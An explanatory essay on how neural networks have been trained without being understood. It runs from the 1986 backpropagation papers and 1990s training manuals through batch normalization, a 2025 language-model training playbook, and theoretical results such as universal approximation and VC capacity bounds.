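# Training neural networks without understanding them, from the 1990s to today

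## What it means to train a network and to understand one

A neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers leave the weights to a training procedure, which runs the network on examples with known answers and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Since the 1990s, companies and laboratories have used this method to read handwriting, recognize speech and, more recently, write text. The people who train these networks can usually state exactly how they did it, but they can say far less about how the finished network arrives at its answers.

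How much less we understand depends on what counts as an explanation. The easiest place to start is with a network we understand completely.

### A network with nine numbers

Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and sends out a result that depends on the total. Input units hold the data and output units give the answer. Between them are hidden units, whose roles come from training rather than from a designer.

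The classic task that needs hidden units is exclusive-or, where each of two inputs is 0 or 1 and the right answer is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the inputs connect straight to the output, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, and the output comes on when its total is above zero. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be positive. It must come on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive. Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the output also comes on when both inputs are 1, when it should be off, and no choice of weights and bias can prevent this.

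Two hidden units do. Let each unit send 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise, and use these nine numbers:

- The OR unit has weights 1 and 1 from the inputs, and bias −0.5.
- The AND unit has weights 1 and 1 from the inputs, and bias −1.5.
- The output unit has weight 1 from the OR unit, weight −1 from the AND unit, and bias −0.5.

| Inputs | OR unit: total, result | AND unit: total, result | Total at output | Answer |
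|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5, off | −1.5, off | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, on | −0.5, off | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, on | −0.5, off | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5, on | 0.5, on | −0.5 | 0 |

The network computes "one or the other, but not both". A reader who has followed the table can also predict what damage would do. Without the AND unit, the network would compute plain OR and get one of the four input pairs wrong. This kind of test, in which researchers remove a part to see what changes, is called ablation.

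Trained networks sometimes end up close to this design. In their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks on parity, the task of telling whether the input contains an odd number of 1s. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs. In the basic pattern they found, the hidden units count how many inputs are on. The first unit comes on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. With two inputs, the first unit computes OR and the second computes AND.

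But when they trained a network on exclusive-or itself, with one hidden unit and some direct connections from input to output, it reached a different solution after 558 sweeps through the four cases. The hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on, and then shut the output off. The direct connections shut the output off when both inputs were on. This network gives the same four answers as the nine-number one, so a person who saw only the answers could not tell which was in use.

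### One step of training

The on-off units in the table are easy to read but useless for training, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams therefore used units with a smooth S-shaped response, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the unit's total input and y is its output. With these units, every small change in a weight has a small, calculable effect on the error.

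Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined the error E as half the sum, over all examples and all output units, of (y − d)², where d is the desired output. The simplest update for a weight w is

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes, and ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The weight goes down if raising it would increase the error, and up if raising it would reduce the error. Backpropagation computes ∂E/∂w for every weight in the network in two passes, one forward to get the outputs and one backward to propagate the error through the network.

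In an example with made-up numbers, an output unit gives 0.6 when the right answer is 1. A hidden unit sends it 0.5 along a connection of weight 1.5.

1. The error changes with the output at the rate y − d, which is −0.4.
2. The slope of the S-curve at that point is y(1 − y), or 0.24. Multiplying gives −0.096, the rate at which the error changes with the output unit's total.
3. The connection carried 0.5, so for its weight the rate is −0.096 × 0.5 = −0.048.
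4. With ε = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.024, from 1.5 to 1.524.

To reach the weights one layer further down, the procedure multiplies −0.096 by the old weight of 1.5 to get −0.144, the rate at which the error changes with the hidden unit's output. It then repeats the same steps from there. If a hidden unit feeds several others, the procedure adds up the products from each connection. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, thousands or millions of times.

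The procedure contains no instructions about OR, AND or counting. It starts from small random weights, because hidden units that began identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The hidden units' roles come from the examples and the starting weights. The result is sometimes neat, as with the 1986 paper's network for detecting mirror symmetry, which needed only two hidden units. Training occasionally fails. Rumelhart and colleagues ran exclusive-or hundreds of times, and twice the network got stuck, outputting 0.5 for two of the four cases however long they continued.

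### From nine numbers to a trillion

A person reading one number a second could read the whole exclusive-or network in nine seconds. LeNet, a 1990s network that recognized handwritten digits, had tens of thousands of weights, which would take a few working days to read. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a language model with 1 trillion parameters (weights and biases together) (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Reading them all would take about 32,000 years without a break.

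Some networks use only some of their parameters in each calculation. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) describes a network of similar size that uses 55 billion parameters for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Reading just the parameters used for one token would still take more than 1,700 years.

Size is only part of the problem, though. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that even the small networks that recognize handwritten characters are hard to compress into a form people can read. Those networks are far closer in size to the exclusive-or example than to a language model.

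### Four things called understanding

People who say that nobody understands neural networks and people who reply that we do are often talking about different kinds of understanding, of which there are at least four.

Calculus explains why the learning rule reduces error. The update moves each weight against the slope of the error, so a small enough step reduces the error unless the slope is already zero. Rumelhart and colleagues stated the main limit of this explanation in 1986. The procedure may stop at a point where every small step increases the error, even though a better set of weights exists elsewhere. They had rarely seen this do much harm. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, add that knowing the rule for one step is not enough to predict the course of a whole training run. The course depends on the starting weights and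 the data, and each update changes the conditions for the next. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because removing its sources would change how the networks learn.

*Why the result generalizes.* A network generalizes if it performs well on examples that were not in the training set. The exclusive-or network doesn't need to generalize because training covers all four possible inputs, but a digit reader does because people write the same digit in different ways. The standard check is the held-out test, which measures the error on examples kept out of training. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers usually accept a network that does well on this test, and otherwise change the settings and train again. A good result shows that the network generalizes, at least to examples like the ones held out, but it doesn't explain why, so researchers have no firm grounds for predicting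 what will happen on examples of a different kind.

Understanding a network can mean knowing why it gave one particular output. A bank customer might ask this after a network refuses them a loan. For the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, the answer is that the AND unit cancelled the OR unit. In a sense, every network has such an answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that one can always write out the full computation on a given input, and that this trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. But it grants that the trace is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For Ergo, the trace would involve 55 billion parameters per token.

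One way to understand a network is to find which internal mechanism produces a behaviour across a whole class of cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, sets two conditions for this kind of analysis. It must examine the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims by intervening on the network, for instance by ablating parts of it. The second condition matters because a network can contain information it doesn't use. An investigator might be able to tell from a set of hidden units whether a sentence is in the past tense, but the network may not use those units to choose its next word. To find out, she has to change them and see whether the network's choice changes.

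Philosophers draw somewhat different distinctions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects several, including Boge's between how a network learns and what it learns, and Søgaard's between why an input led to an output and why training data led to these parameter values. Søgaard's question about parameter values doesn't fit neatly into any of the four senses, because someone could fully know the learning rule, and even know the mechanism, without knowing why this data produced this mechanism and not another.

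### Why a full list of weights is not enough

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute anything the network computes, but the weights alone don't explain why the network generalizes, why it gave a particular output, or which mechanism produces a behaviour. The nine numbers above seem transparent only because a reader can translate them into the rule "one or the other, but not both".

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares neural networks with physics. A physicist's equations may fail to match the material object they describe, but a neural network is its equations, so no mismatch can arise. How well we can predict its behavior therefore depends on whether anyone can make sense of those equations.

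Lillicrap and Kording offer a reason why people so often cannot. Fewer than 100 lines of code, they observe, suffice to define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and students come to understand those lines. The trained result has millions of weights, and the authors knew nobody who felt they grasped how it worked. In their view understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. For the board game Go nobody has found any comparable set of rules, and every short list leaves out a great deal that matters. Most of what a capable network contains comes from the world, they argue, and much of the world consists of particulars that follow from nothing simpler. (Their example is balloons, which are rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns, and red in a famous song.)

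One can dispute this argument on two points. First, a description may be useful without being complete. Temperature and pressure, for example, tell us a good deal about a gas without describing its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reject that comparison for brains because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. The units of a trained network are not interchangeable either. Their objection seems right for a complete working model, but it is less persuasive against partial descriptions, which they allow may be interesting. Second, they treat compactness as necessary "at least so far", but admit that people might learn to reason about systems that have no short description.

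Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models do, meaning their capabilities and behaviours, and what people understand about the internal mechanisms behind it. They attribute the gap to the fact that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Because the definition concerns mechanisms, neither a complete theory of generalization nor a proof that the learning rule always finds the best weights would close the gap. They also warn that it may widen as models grow.

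### From 1986 to language models

Neural networks existed before the method that made them useful. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a trainable network, in 1957, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a close study of what such networks could not compute. People at the time could already build an exclusive-or network by choosing the weights by hand, like the nine numbers on the previous pages.

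According to *Breaking Through*, a university teaching chapter, researchers lacked a broadly effective way to make a network with hidden units find its own weights. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) describes a scientific controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

Backpropagation revived research on neural networks. Several people had independently developed versions of the method before the 1986 papers made it popular. Connectionism, the movement that modelled thought with neural networks, developed around the method. In the 1990s, trained networks such as LeNet went into commercial use.

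Around 2000, many researchers moved from neural networks to other methods, especially support vector machines, which rest on cleaner mathematics. MIT News' *Explained*, an article for general readers, attributes the move to the opacity of neural networks. That is a large claim, made in only a couple of sentences, and the cleaner mathematics might be enough to explain the move.

Neural networks returned to prominence after 2012, with graphics chips that made much larger networks practical and with AlexNet, a network for recognizing objects in photographs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that research groups, which had mostly built their own models for each study, also began to share a few large ones that were more capable and harder to understand. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, appeared in 2017, and within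 three years researchers had found that just making models and their training text much larger brought large gains. The term "mechanistic interpretability" came into wider use during this last period, long after researchers first attempted such work.

### Two accounts of the gap

According to a popular account, people came to depend on networks they could not explain because nobody looked inside them. In this account, training worked and the test scores were good, so engineers treated each network as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs they knew but whose workings they did not. MIT News comes close to this view when it calls the strategies of 1980s networks "indecipherable", though that word describes whether people could work out the strategies, not whether they tried.

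Mueller and colleagues give the opposite account, in which researchers tried to understand networks from the start. They say the 1986 backpropagation paper was arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, because it examined a network's weights to work out what the network was doing. Through the 1990s, other researchers analyzed small networks by hand, pruned larger ones until they could analyze those too, and wrote programs to turn networks into rules or decision trees. But larger networks produced more rules, and past a certain size the rules were as hard to follow as the network. Barez and colleagues also trace the effort to understand what networks learn back to the 1980s. Both surveys are by interpretability researchers, who have some reason to look for early examples of their own field.

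If the accounts describe different people, they conflict less than they seem to. A psychologist studying a network of a few dozen units and an engineer installing one in a factory had different reasons to look inside, so what one did is poor evidence of what the other did. It also matters what the people who looked inside established, since labelling a hidden unit is much easier than showing by ablation that the label is right.

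Lillicrap and Kording's argument particularly challenges the second account, which says that the methods did not scale and so suggests that better ones might have. If what a large network has learned has no compact form, no method for producing short, readable rules would have scaled, however good it was. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved this, and they allow that people may one day understand a network trained on a large collection of photographs.

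## What training manuals record, from the 1990s to today

People who trained neural networks in the 1990s wrote a lot of advice for one another, and it is some of the best evidence of what they knew. They derived some of their rules from mathematics, had only rough reasons for others, and had simply found that the rest worked.

In *Efficient Backprop*, Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) collected tricks that they complained were "rarely exposed in serious technical publications", and tried to explain why the tricks worked. The chapter grew out of a 1996 workshop talk, *The BackPropagation CookBook*, and opened the book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (1998). Beginners could turn to a list of frequently asked questions on comp.ai.neural-nets, an internet discussion group. *Neural Network FAQ, part 2 of 7* (Sarle, 1997) explained how to train a network, and *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ,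 Part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 1997) explained how to get one to generalize. Sarle, a statistician at the software company SAS, kept revising the list until 2002, so some of the advice below may date from after the 1990s.

### Choosing the layers

The user first had to decide how many hidden units to use and whether to put them in one layer or two. Sarle told beginners to start with one hidden unit or none, train the network, then add a few units and train again. They were to stop adding units when the network began to overfit, which means fitting accidents of the training examples along with the real pattern.

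Some books offered quicker rules, such as choosing a number of hidden units between the number of inputs and the number of outputs. Two test problems in Sarle's list show how far off this rule can be. In one, the network gets the two coordinates of a point on a chessboard and must identify which of the 64 squares contains it. The rule gives between 2 and 64 hidden units, but the task needs none. In the other, the network must tell which of two intertwined spirals a point belongs to. With two inputs and one output, the rule allows at most two hidden units, but a network with one hidden layer needs about 50.

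Sarle's rough reason for adding a second hidden layer was that each unit in it can fit one hill or valley in the function the network has to learn. He tested this on a function with one hill and one valley. A network with a single hidden layer of 50 units and 201 weights reached an error of 0.008 on test data. A network with four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second reached 0.009 with only 25 weights. But when he added a third unit to the second layer, the error rose to 0.021, even though the larger network can compute everything the smaller one can. He blamed local minima, where training can get stuck, as Rumelhart and colleagues had warned. Users therefore had a reason to try two layers, but still had to find the number of units by experiment.

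### Standardizing the inputs

To standardize an input, the user subtracts its average over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation (a measure of spread), which gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sarle points out that this is rarely necessary in theory, because the weights and biases can undo any change of scale.

Sarle's reasons for doing it anyway concern the start of training. A hidden unit with two inputs divides the plane along a line, with totals above zero on one side and below zero on the other. Small random weights and biases put most of these lines near the point where both inputs are 0. Sarle plotted the lines for 100 hidden units and found that very few cross the data if it lies between 9 and 10 on both inputs. Most units then start by responding nearly the same way to every example, and training may never recover.

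Le Cun and colleagues add an argument from the update formula. The change to each weight into a unit is the unit's error signal times the input on that connection. If all the inputs are positive, all the changes for a given example have the same sign, so the weights must rise or fall together. When one weight needs to rise and another to fall, training can reach the right values only by zigzagging.

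### Setting the initial weights

The manuals' best derivation concerns the size of the random starting weights. Suppose a unit has 100 unrelated, standardized inputs, and its weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each product of weight and input then has variance s² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The variances of unrelated quantities add, so the unit's total has variance 100s² and standard deviation 10s.

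The next table compares two choices of s for a unit with the S-shaped response used in the 1986 papers. The last row assumes the totals follow a bell curve, which is a fair approximation with 100 inputs.

| | Weights of standard deviation 0.1 | Weights of standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 1 | 10 |
| Output when the total is one standard deviation above zero | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
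| Slope of the S-curve at that total | 0.197 | 0.000045 |
| Share of totals above 5 or below −5 | under one in a million | about 62% |

Backpropagation multiplies the correction to every incoming weight by the slope. At a total of 10 the slope is about 4,300 times smaller than at a total of 1, so a step that would have moved a weight by 0.024 moves it by less than 0.00001. The unit is stuck at the flat end of its curve, where small changes to its weights barely change its output. It still learns something from examples that produce totals near zero, but it hardly learns from most examples. In a network with several such layers, backpropagation multiplies these tiny slopes together.

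For n inputs, the same argument gives a standard deviation of 1/√n, a rule that Le Cun and colleagues derive. Sarle also tells users to divide by the square root of the number of units in a large layer, but he doesn't include the derivation, and he offers several starting ranges to divide, some about ten times as wide as others. The choice of numerator was more a matter of taste. Boers and Kuiper, two researchers of the period, drew their weights from between −3/√n and 3/√n and gave no mathematical reason for the 3.

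Later users did not always follow the rule. LibreTexts' *Weight initialization*, which reproduces a textbook chapter, first uses a standard deviation of 1 for the starting weights, then calls that choice "quite ad hoc" and shows the trouble it causes in a unit with 1,000 inputs. Chintala (2014) reported that well-chosen starting weights let him remove one type of layer from AlexNet, the image network of 2012, with no rise in error, and he referred readers to the 1998 chapter for the explanation. Bengio (2017) still told students, in French course slides, that setting the initial weights is not an exact science but makes a difference.

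### Choosing the learning rate

In the simplest case, one can calculate which values of the learning rate ε will work. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is roughly ½hw², where w is the distance of one weight from its best value and h measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step turns w into (1 − εh)w, so training settles only if ε is below 2/h. If h = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance by a tenth at every step, while a rate of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weight jumps across the valley and lands further away each time.

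If a second weight has an h of 100, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 or that weight will diverge, and at that rate the first weight covers less than 2% of its remaining distance per step. Curvatures this uneven easily come from the data, since an input with values ten times as large produces a curvature 100 times as large, which is another reason to standardize the inputs.

The calculation assumes constant curvature, but in a network with hidden units the curvature often changes dramatically during training. Sarle therefore recommended trial and error. He suggested a starting rate of 0.1 for users who updated the weights after a pass through all the examples, and 0.01 for those who updated after every example. They should raise the rate if the error fell very slowly and lower it if the error swung wildly. People had proposed many ways to set the rate automatically when updating after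 every example, but he thought most of them didn't work. Others adjusted the rate for each unit according to how many connections it received, which Schraudolph and Sejnowski called ad hoc.

Sarle wanted most users to replace plain backpropagation with older methods of numerical optimization, which also take account of curvature. One of these, Levenberg–Marquardt, often ended with a lower error than its rivals, and he added, "I know of no theoretical explanation for this empirical finding." Le Cun and colleagues argued that most of the classical methods using curvature were impractical for large networks. They and Sarle were advising people with networks of different sizes, and Sarle would probably not have objected, since he also said that the methods best at handling difficult curvature suit networks with few weights.

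### Stopping early and comparing runs

A network that trains for too long may overfit. To prevent this, the user tests the network repeatedly on held-out examples during training, then goes back to the weights that gave the lowest error. Sarle lists this practice, called early stopping, among five remedies for overfitting that he says rest on "well-understood theory". He does not say this of a sixth remedy, combining the answers of several networks. For linear models, researchers had proved that early stopping can improve the expected result on new examples.

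A user can't work out from the proof when to stop training. The error on the held-out examples goes up and down, and the first rise may be temporary. In the chapter *Early Stopping — But When?* in the 1998 book, Lutz Prechelt compared stopping rules over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Rules that stopped later improved generalization by about 4% on average but made training take about four times as long. With these results, a user could choose sensibly between speed and accuracy, but the choice would be based on experience.

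The other remedies show a similar gap between theory and practice. Sarle could prove that adding the right amount of random noise to the training inputs always helps a linear model, but he knew of no way to calculate from the training data an amount guaranteed to help.

The user also had to run the procedure many times, because different random starting weights lead to different networks. Sarle recommended between 10 and 1,000 starts. To choose the number of hidden units, he advised users to train networks of several sizes and keep the one with the lowest estimated error on new examples. This method is statistically sound if the new examples resemble the old ones. He called the network's answers "notoriously unreliable" for cases outside the range of the training data or inside large holes in it. If a user picks the best of 100 networks by their error on the same held-out examples, the choice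 depends partly on luck, so a fair estimate of the chosen network's error requires a fresh set of examples.

### Inputs and hidden units

A user could follow all this advice without knowing what any hidden unit did. Sarle's checklist for people whose networks won't learn covers outliers, standardizing, the number of hidden units, initial weights, learning rates and a nine-step test for mistakes in the gradient calculation, but it doesn't include finding out what the hidden units respond to.

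He explained what hidden units can do in general, such as drawing a line through the data or helping to fit a hill, but he was pessimistic about knowing what the units of one trained network are doing. He compared networks with a statistical method that builds its answer from a few separate curves, which a person may be able to interpret. A network with one hidden layer can learn whatever that method can, he wrote, but "there is little hope of interpretability".

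Users did want to know which inputs mattered. The list included the question "How to measure importance of inputs?", but Sarle's answer was too long for the list. He linked instead to a separate document and to a bibliography of research papers, with the warning "don't believe everything you read in those papers."

One popular method for measuring an input's importance came from Garson in 1991. R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) describes how the analyst follows every connection from an input through the hidden layer to the output, tallies the weights along the way, and compares the result with the tallies for the other inputs. Long afterwards, a user called rboire tried to measure importance from the weights and asked about it on SAS's forum. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, replied that the company didn't generally advise this because completely different sets of weights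 can produce the same model, and she referred him to Sarle's document.

Suppose, for example, that a network receives the same temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. After standardizing, the two inputs are identical, so a hidden unit computes the same total whether its weights on them are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 50 and −49. The three networks always give the same answer, but an analyst looking only at the weights would conclude that the Celsius reading is all-important in the first, useless in the second, and about as important as the Fahrenheit reading in the third. The analyst could instead remove each input in turn and retrain, but each would look unimportant because the network can do without either reading as long as it keeps the other. The analyst therefore has to define importance before measuring it.

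### Batch normalization and its explanation

By 2012 *Tricks of the Trade* had reached a second edition. In its preface, Montavon and Müller warn that tricks "may not necessarily have solid theoretical foundations or formal validation". The most successful trick of the following years came with its inventors' explanation of why it worked, which has held up less well than the trick itself.

The idea behind it was older. Course notes from Willamette University, where one of the book's editors taught, point out that the argument for standardizing inputs also applies to hidden units, since their outputs are inputs to the next layer. The notes add that this would be hard to do because the weights into the hidden units keep changing during training.

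In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced a practical way to keep each hidden unit's totals on a steady scale during training. Networks by then were usually trained on small batches of examples. For each unit, the method takes the totals over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the totals on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If changes in earlier weights later raise the totals to 20, 40, 60 and 80, the results are the same. Training also adjusts two further numbers per unit, which set the scale and offset that work best. With this addition, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

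Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain from batch normalization to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever the earlier layers change, the later layers receive inputs with a different distribution and have to adjust. Batch normalization was supposed to keep that distribution steady.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to later layers steady. They trained one network without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added right after the normalizing step. The noise had a different mean and spread at every training step, so it brought back the instability that the method was supposed to remove. The later layers of the noisy network received less steady inputs than those of the network without batch normalization,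 but the noisy network still trained better than that one and about as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization. The team also measured how much updates to earlier layers changed the gradient for later ones, and found that batch normalization didn't reliably reduce this change.

This is strong evidence against the original explanation, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause directly and the benefit remained. They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so that a gradient stays a good guide over a longer distance and larger steps are safe. They supported this with measurements and with proofs that hold under certain assumptions. Engineers had been using the method for three years by then, and they had no need to change their networks.

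### Trial runs in 2025

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* in October 2025. It is an account of how its staff trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. They started from recipes that had worked before and changed something only if a trial run showed that the change helped or at least did no harm. (They call these runs "ablations", but what they vary is the training recipe, not a trained network.)

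Hugging Face's team still chose the learning rate by trial, training versions of the model on 100 billion tokens each at several rates. A rate of 0.0002 did much better than 0.0001. A rate of 0.0003 did slightly better still, but the team worried that it might make the long run unstable, so they settled on 0.0002. Researchers have derived rules for carrying some settings over from small networks to large ones, but the team still needed these experiments. Trial runs and debugging took 161,280 hours of processor time, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

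Much of the debugging went into a problem with the initial weights. After 1 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The staff had split each layer across several processors, and the software gave every processor the same random seed, so parts of a layer that should have started out different had the same initial weights. Rumelhart and colleagues had warned in 1986 that units which begin identical stay identical. The staff confirmed the fault by comparing small trial runs with and without the splitting, then restarted the main run from the beginning.

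### Skill that nobody wrote down

A manual records what its author could put into words and thought worth including. Sarle wrote his checklist for inexperienced users and remarked that experts "may try more daring methods", but he didn't list those methods. He also quoted a member of the discussion group who had written an optimization program and found it hard even to find the necessary technical information. Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, most of them at Google, made a similar complaint in their *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), writing that getting networks to work well still takes a great deal of toil and guesswork, and that people rarely document the recipes they use.

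Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may be able to tell from an error curve which setting to change without being able to state a rule for it. Written advice can't show how common this skill was in the 1990s, or whether it went beyond a feel for how training behaves to some idea of what the network was computing. Studies of hidden units appeared in journals that a beginner looking for a learning rate would have had no reason to read, so the missing step in Sarle's checklist doesn't prove that nobody examined those units.

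## What mathematical theory explained and left open

While practitioners traded advice, mathematicians, statisticians and physicists were proving theorems about what neural networks can represent and how well they can be expected to generalize. Most of these theorems cover every network of a given design, whatever its weights, so nobody had to look inside a trained network to prove them.

### What a network can represent

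In the late 1980s nobody knew whether the recent successes of networks with hidden units reflected a general ability or a lucky choice of problems. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over any bounded range of inputs, if the layer has enough units. Others proved similar theorems at about the same time.

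With a single input, it is easy to see why this works. A hidden unit with a very large weight has an S-curve so steep that it is almost a step. Take a unit that steps up at 0.3 and subtract one that steps up at 0.4, and the result is a block between 0.3 and 0.4. A hundred such blocks side by side, each with its own height, roughly trace a curve, and a thousand trace it more closely. (The proof for many inputs takes a different route.)

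Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails at a task, it has too few hidden units, training has not found good weights, or the inputs do not determine the answer. Their theorem does not give the number of units a task needs or guarantee that backpropagation will find the right weights. They also thought it showed that the successes of the time were not flukes. That seems too strong, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, yet a polynomial with many terms is the textbook example of a model that fits its training data perfectly and predicts new data badly.

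The same paper contains a less famous theorem that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n examples exactly, whatever answers they are paired with. A large enough network can therefore memorize its training set, including any wrong answers, but this ability doesn't explain why it does well on new examples.

### What capacity bounds guarantee

Suppose training picks one function from a fixed list, and the chosen function gets 1,000 random examples right. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of all cases would get them all right with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. If the list contains a million functions, the chance that at least one function this inaccurate gets every example right is still less than 1 in 10³⁹, so we can be confident that the chosen function is wrong on less than 10% of cases. If the list contains 10⁶⁰ functions, the calculation no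 longer rules out that the chosen function is this inaccurate. The more functions training can choose from, the more examples we need before a good fit is strong evidence of accuracy on new cases.

A network's weights vary continuously, so the list of functions it can compute is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two Soviet mathematicians, replaced the length of the list with a measure of capacity now called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that the family of functions can label yes or no in every possible combination. A single on-off unit with two inputs can label three points in all eight ways, as long as they don't lie on one line. No set of four points exists that it can label in all sixteen ways. On the corners of a square, for example, it cannot compute exclusive-or. Its VC dimension is therefore 3.

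In a standard form of the bound, with 95% confidence,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √([h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80] / n)

where n is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of work by statistical physicists, gives the size of LeNet-5, a version of the digit reader, as about 61,000 parameters. It learned from 60,000 examples. Let us set h at 60,000 too, which is charitable, because a network's capacity can be well above its number of weights. Then h/n is 1, and the expression under the root is ln 2 + 1, or 1.69, plus a negligible amount. Its square root is 1.30.

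The formula therefore allows an error of up to 130%. Since no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time, the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. LeNet-5's measured error on new digits was about 1%, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because it set only an upper limit and didn't predict that the network would fail. Bringing the added term down to 10% would require about 50 million examples, or a network with a capacity of about 70.

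The bound is so loose because it holds for every possible source of data and every training method, even one designed to pick the worst function that fits the training examples. It assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so even a tight bound would not apply to a different kind of input.

Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number for how well it classifies new examples. For networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units, his bound on the error includes a term that grows roughly as A³√(ln d / n), where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, and A is a limit on the summed magnitudes of the weights into any one unit. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. This gave users a reason for weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, and for early stopping,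 which also keeps the weights from growing very large.

Bartlett's result explains how a huge network could generalize, but the error bounds it gives are seldom low enough to be useful. The bound adds a term to the training error that grows with A, the limit on the sum of the absolute values of each unit's weights. For 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, and leaving out constants, this term is about 1% if A is 1 but 132% if A is 5, and no error rate can exceed 100%. Under the manuals' 1/√n rule for random starting weights, where n is the number of inputs, the absolute values for a unit with 784 inputs already add up to about 22 before training.

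### Exact results for simple networks

Physicists calculated how networks perform on average instead of in the worst case, using methods developed for materials with huge numbers of interacting particles. In their standard set-up, a "teacher" network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network of a similar design learns from those labels. If the size of each input and the number of examples grow together, the student's average error depends only on the ratio between them, and theorists can often compute that error exactly.

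Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 that a single unit with N inputs can learn random labels for up to about 2N examples, and beyond that point almost always fails. Others calculated how fast such a unit learns when the labels come from a "teacher", a similar unit with fixed weights. If its weights are chosen at random from all the settings that fit n examples, its error for large n is about 0.62 × N/n. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, this formula gives 6%, while the capacity bound gives 63%. In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla described the training of networks with several hidden units. Instead of tracking every weight, they tracked how closely each hidden unit in the trained network matched each one in the teacher network.

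These results are much sharper than the bounds, but they require random inputs and a teacher of known form. Handwritten digits don't meet these requirements, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent and nobody can write down the teacher that maps pixels to digits.

### Breiman's four questions

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, was not impressed by the growing amount of theory. After reviewing papers for NIPS, the main neural network conference, Breiman (1995), in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, wrote that the field would be better off with "far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry. He listed questions that he considered important and largely unanswered:

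- Why don't networks with very many parameters overfit?
- What is the effective number of parameters?
- Why doesn't backpropagation end up in a poor local minimum?
- When should one stop training?

Some statisticians thought they knew roughly why networks generalized. Bienenstock and Geman, in *Comment* (1994), argued that good performance on new examples comes almost entirely from a representative training set, or from a problem that happens to suit the model. Handwritten digits were an easy case because large, comprehensive collections of them existed. They thought that learning to recognize objects in any position and lighting would be nearly impossible with realistic amounts of data. AlexNet later made great progress on that task, using over a million labelled photographs, far more than most people in 1994 would have called realistic. Bienenstock and Geman were therefore partly right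 about the need for representative data, but they underestimated what networks could learn from training.

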